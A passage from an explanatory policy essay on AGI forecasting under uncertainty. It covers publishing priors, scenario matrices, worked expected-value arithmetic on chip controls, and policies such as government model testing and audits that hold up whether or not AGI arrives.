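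Political pressure is harder to deal with. Once the arithmetic is shown, an official who wants chip controls can work out that raising the prior to about 31 per cent will take the combined estimate past the minister's threshold, and so can companies that want public money. A hidden prior is open to the same pressure, but nobody can see when it changes. An agency could ask several forecasters to write down their priors separately, before they know which policy is under discussion, and report the spread as well as the median. It should also keep a dated record of every change and the reason for it. Publishing the prior is also risky, because Beijing might treat an official American figure of 60 per cent as evidence that AGI is close.

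The matrix's yes-or-no questions also hide the cases in between. Copying might be easy for software and hard for chips, or AI might become superhuman at hacking and stay mediocre at everything else. Sullivan and Feldman reply that officials can think in probabilities along each axis. For example, if China invests moderately in the best models, it is more likely to follow closely behind. This works when the middle case is a weaker version of an extreme one, but less well when it has features of its own. Even a spectrum may not reconcile the two main schools. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027".

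Analysts can split a case in two when the difference matters. In the model paragraph, the 60 per cent chance of AGI could consist of a 20 per cent chance of AGI that rapidly improves itself and a 40 per cent chance of AGI that doesn't. If Country B's chance of a decisive advantage were 70 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, the total would still be 0.184 (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01). But the minister would know that 14 of the roughly 18 percentage points came from self-improving AI, and could ask her agencies to watch for that in particular.

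### Policies that survive a mistake

The two possible errors rarely do equal harm. In the earlier example, chip controls did 1 unit of harm and halved the chance of losing 20. If AGI is reachable, they prevent 0.5 × 0.30 × 20, or 3 units, so a government that misses the warning forgoes a net gain of 2. If AGI is not reachable, they prevent only 0.1 units, so a false alarm does a net 0.9 units of harm. The controls are therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of AGI is above 31 per cent, the same threshold as before. A measure that prevented as much harm but caused only 0.2 units would be worthwhile above 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 2.8), or about 3 per cent, and both advisers would support it.

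A false alarm could prompt an unnecessary crash programme that persuades China to start its own, or sabotage that leads to a war. A missed warning may be impossible to correct if a lead in AI does reinforce itself. For both reasons, the best policies are cheap or easy to reverse.

Government capacity to test AI models is the strongest candidate. Both sides of the joint statement want it, and so did many of the roughly 80 people at the meeting that the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes. People who think AGI is near need independent tests for early warning of self-improving AI, and people who doubt it need them to find out whether a cheap Chinese model is safe for a hospital. The meeting's options also include rehearsing AI emergencies, a channel for laboratories to report incidents, and a coordinating office modelled partly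 on the National Counterterrorism Center. The office would be useful only if it had authority over agencies that already protect their own jurisdictions.

The joint statement adds outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Its signatories also want governments to watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rapid improvement would work, but they agree that letting anyone try it in secret would be dangerous. Both sides think that spreading AI through the economy is generally good. Sullivan and Feldman favour investment in electricity, skilled people and basic research in most of the worlds they consider, because the United States would need these whether it was building a superintelligence or selling ordinary software.

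Other popular measures work well in only some worlds. Guarding the files that make up a trained model is vital in World One, but Sullivan and Feldman think secrecy would achieve little in World Seven, where rivals copy everything anyway, and that giving away safe versions might be better. An open release is a bad choice for anyone unsure which world they are in, because nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded.

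A new Manhattan Project makes sense only in or near World One. Many at the Federation's meeting were sceptical of the idea, and people can expect AGI soon without supporting it. According to the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the practitioners who gave a median date of 2032 would not prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems if they could choose. Most of them already thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they could accept.

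Inexpensive precautions, such as testing models and repairing software, would not be enough if World One turned out to be real. A government that had done nothing more might face a rival whose AI was months ahead and extending its lead. Sullivan and Feldman propose keeping a plan ready for each world. Officials could work out in advance which laboratories, power stations and legal powers a crash programme would need, and which evidence would justify starting it. A plan costs little to write, though a Chinese spy who found it might report that the programme had already begun.
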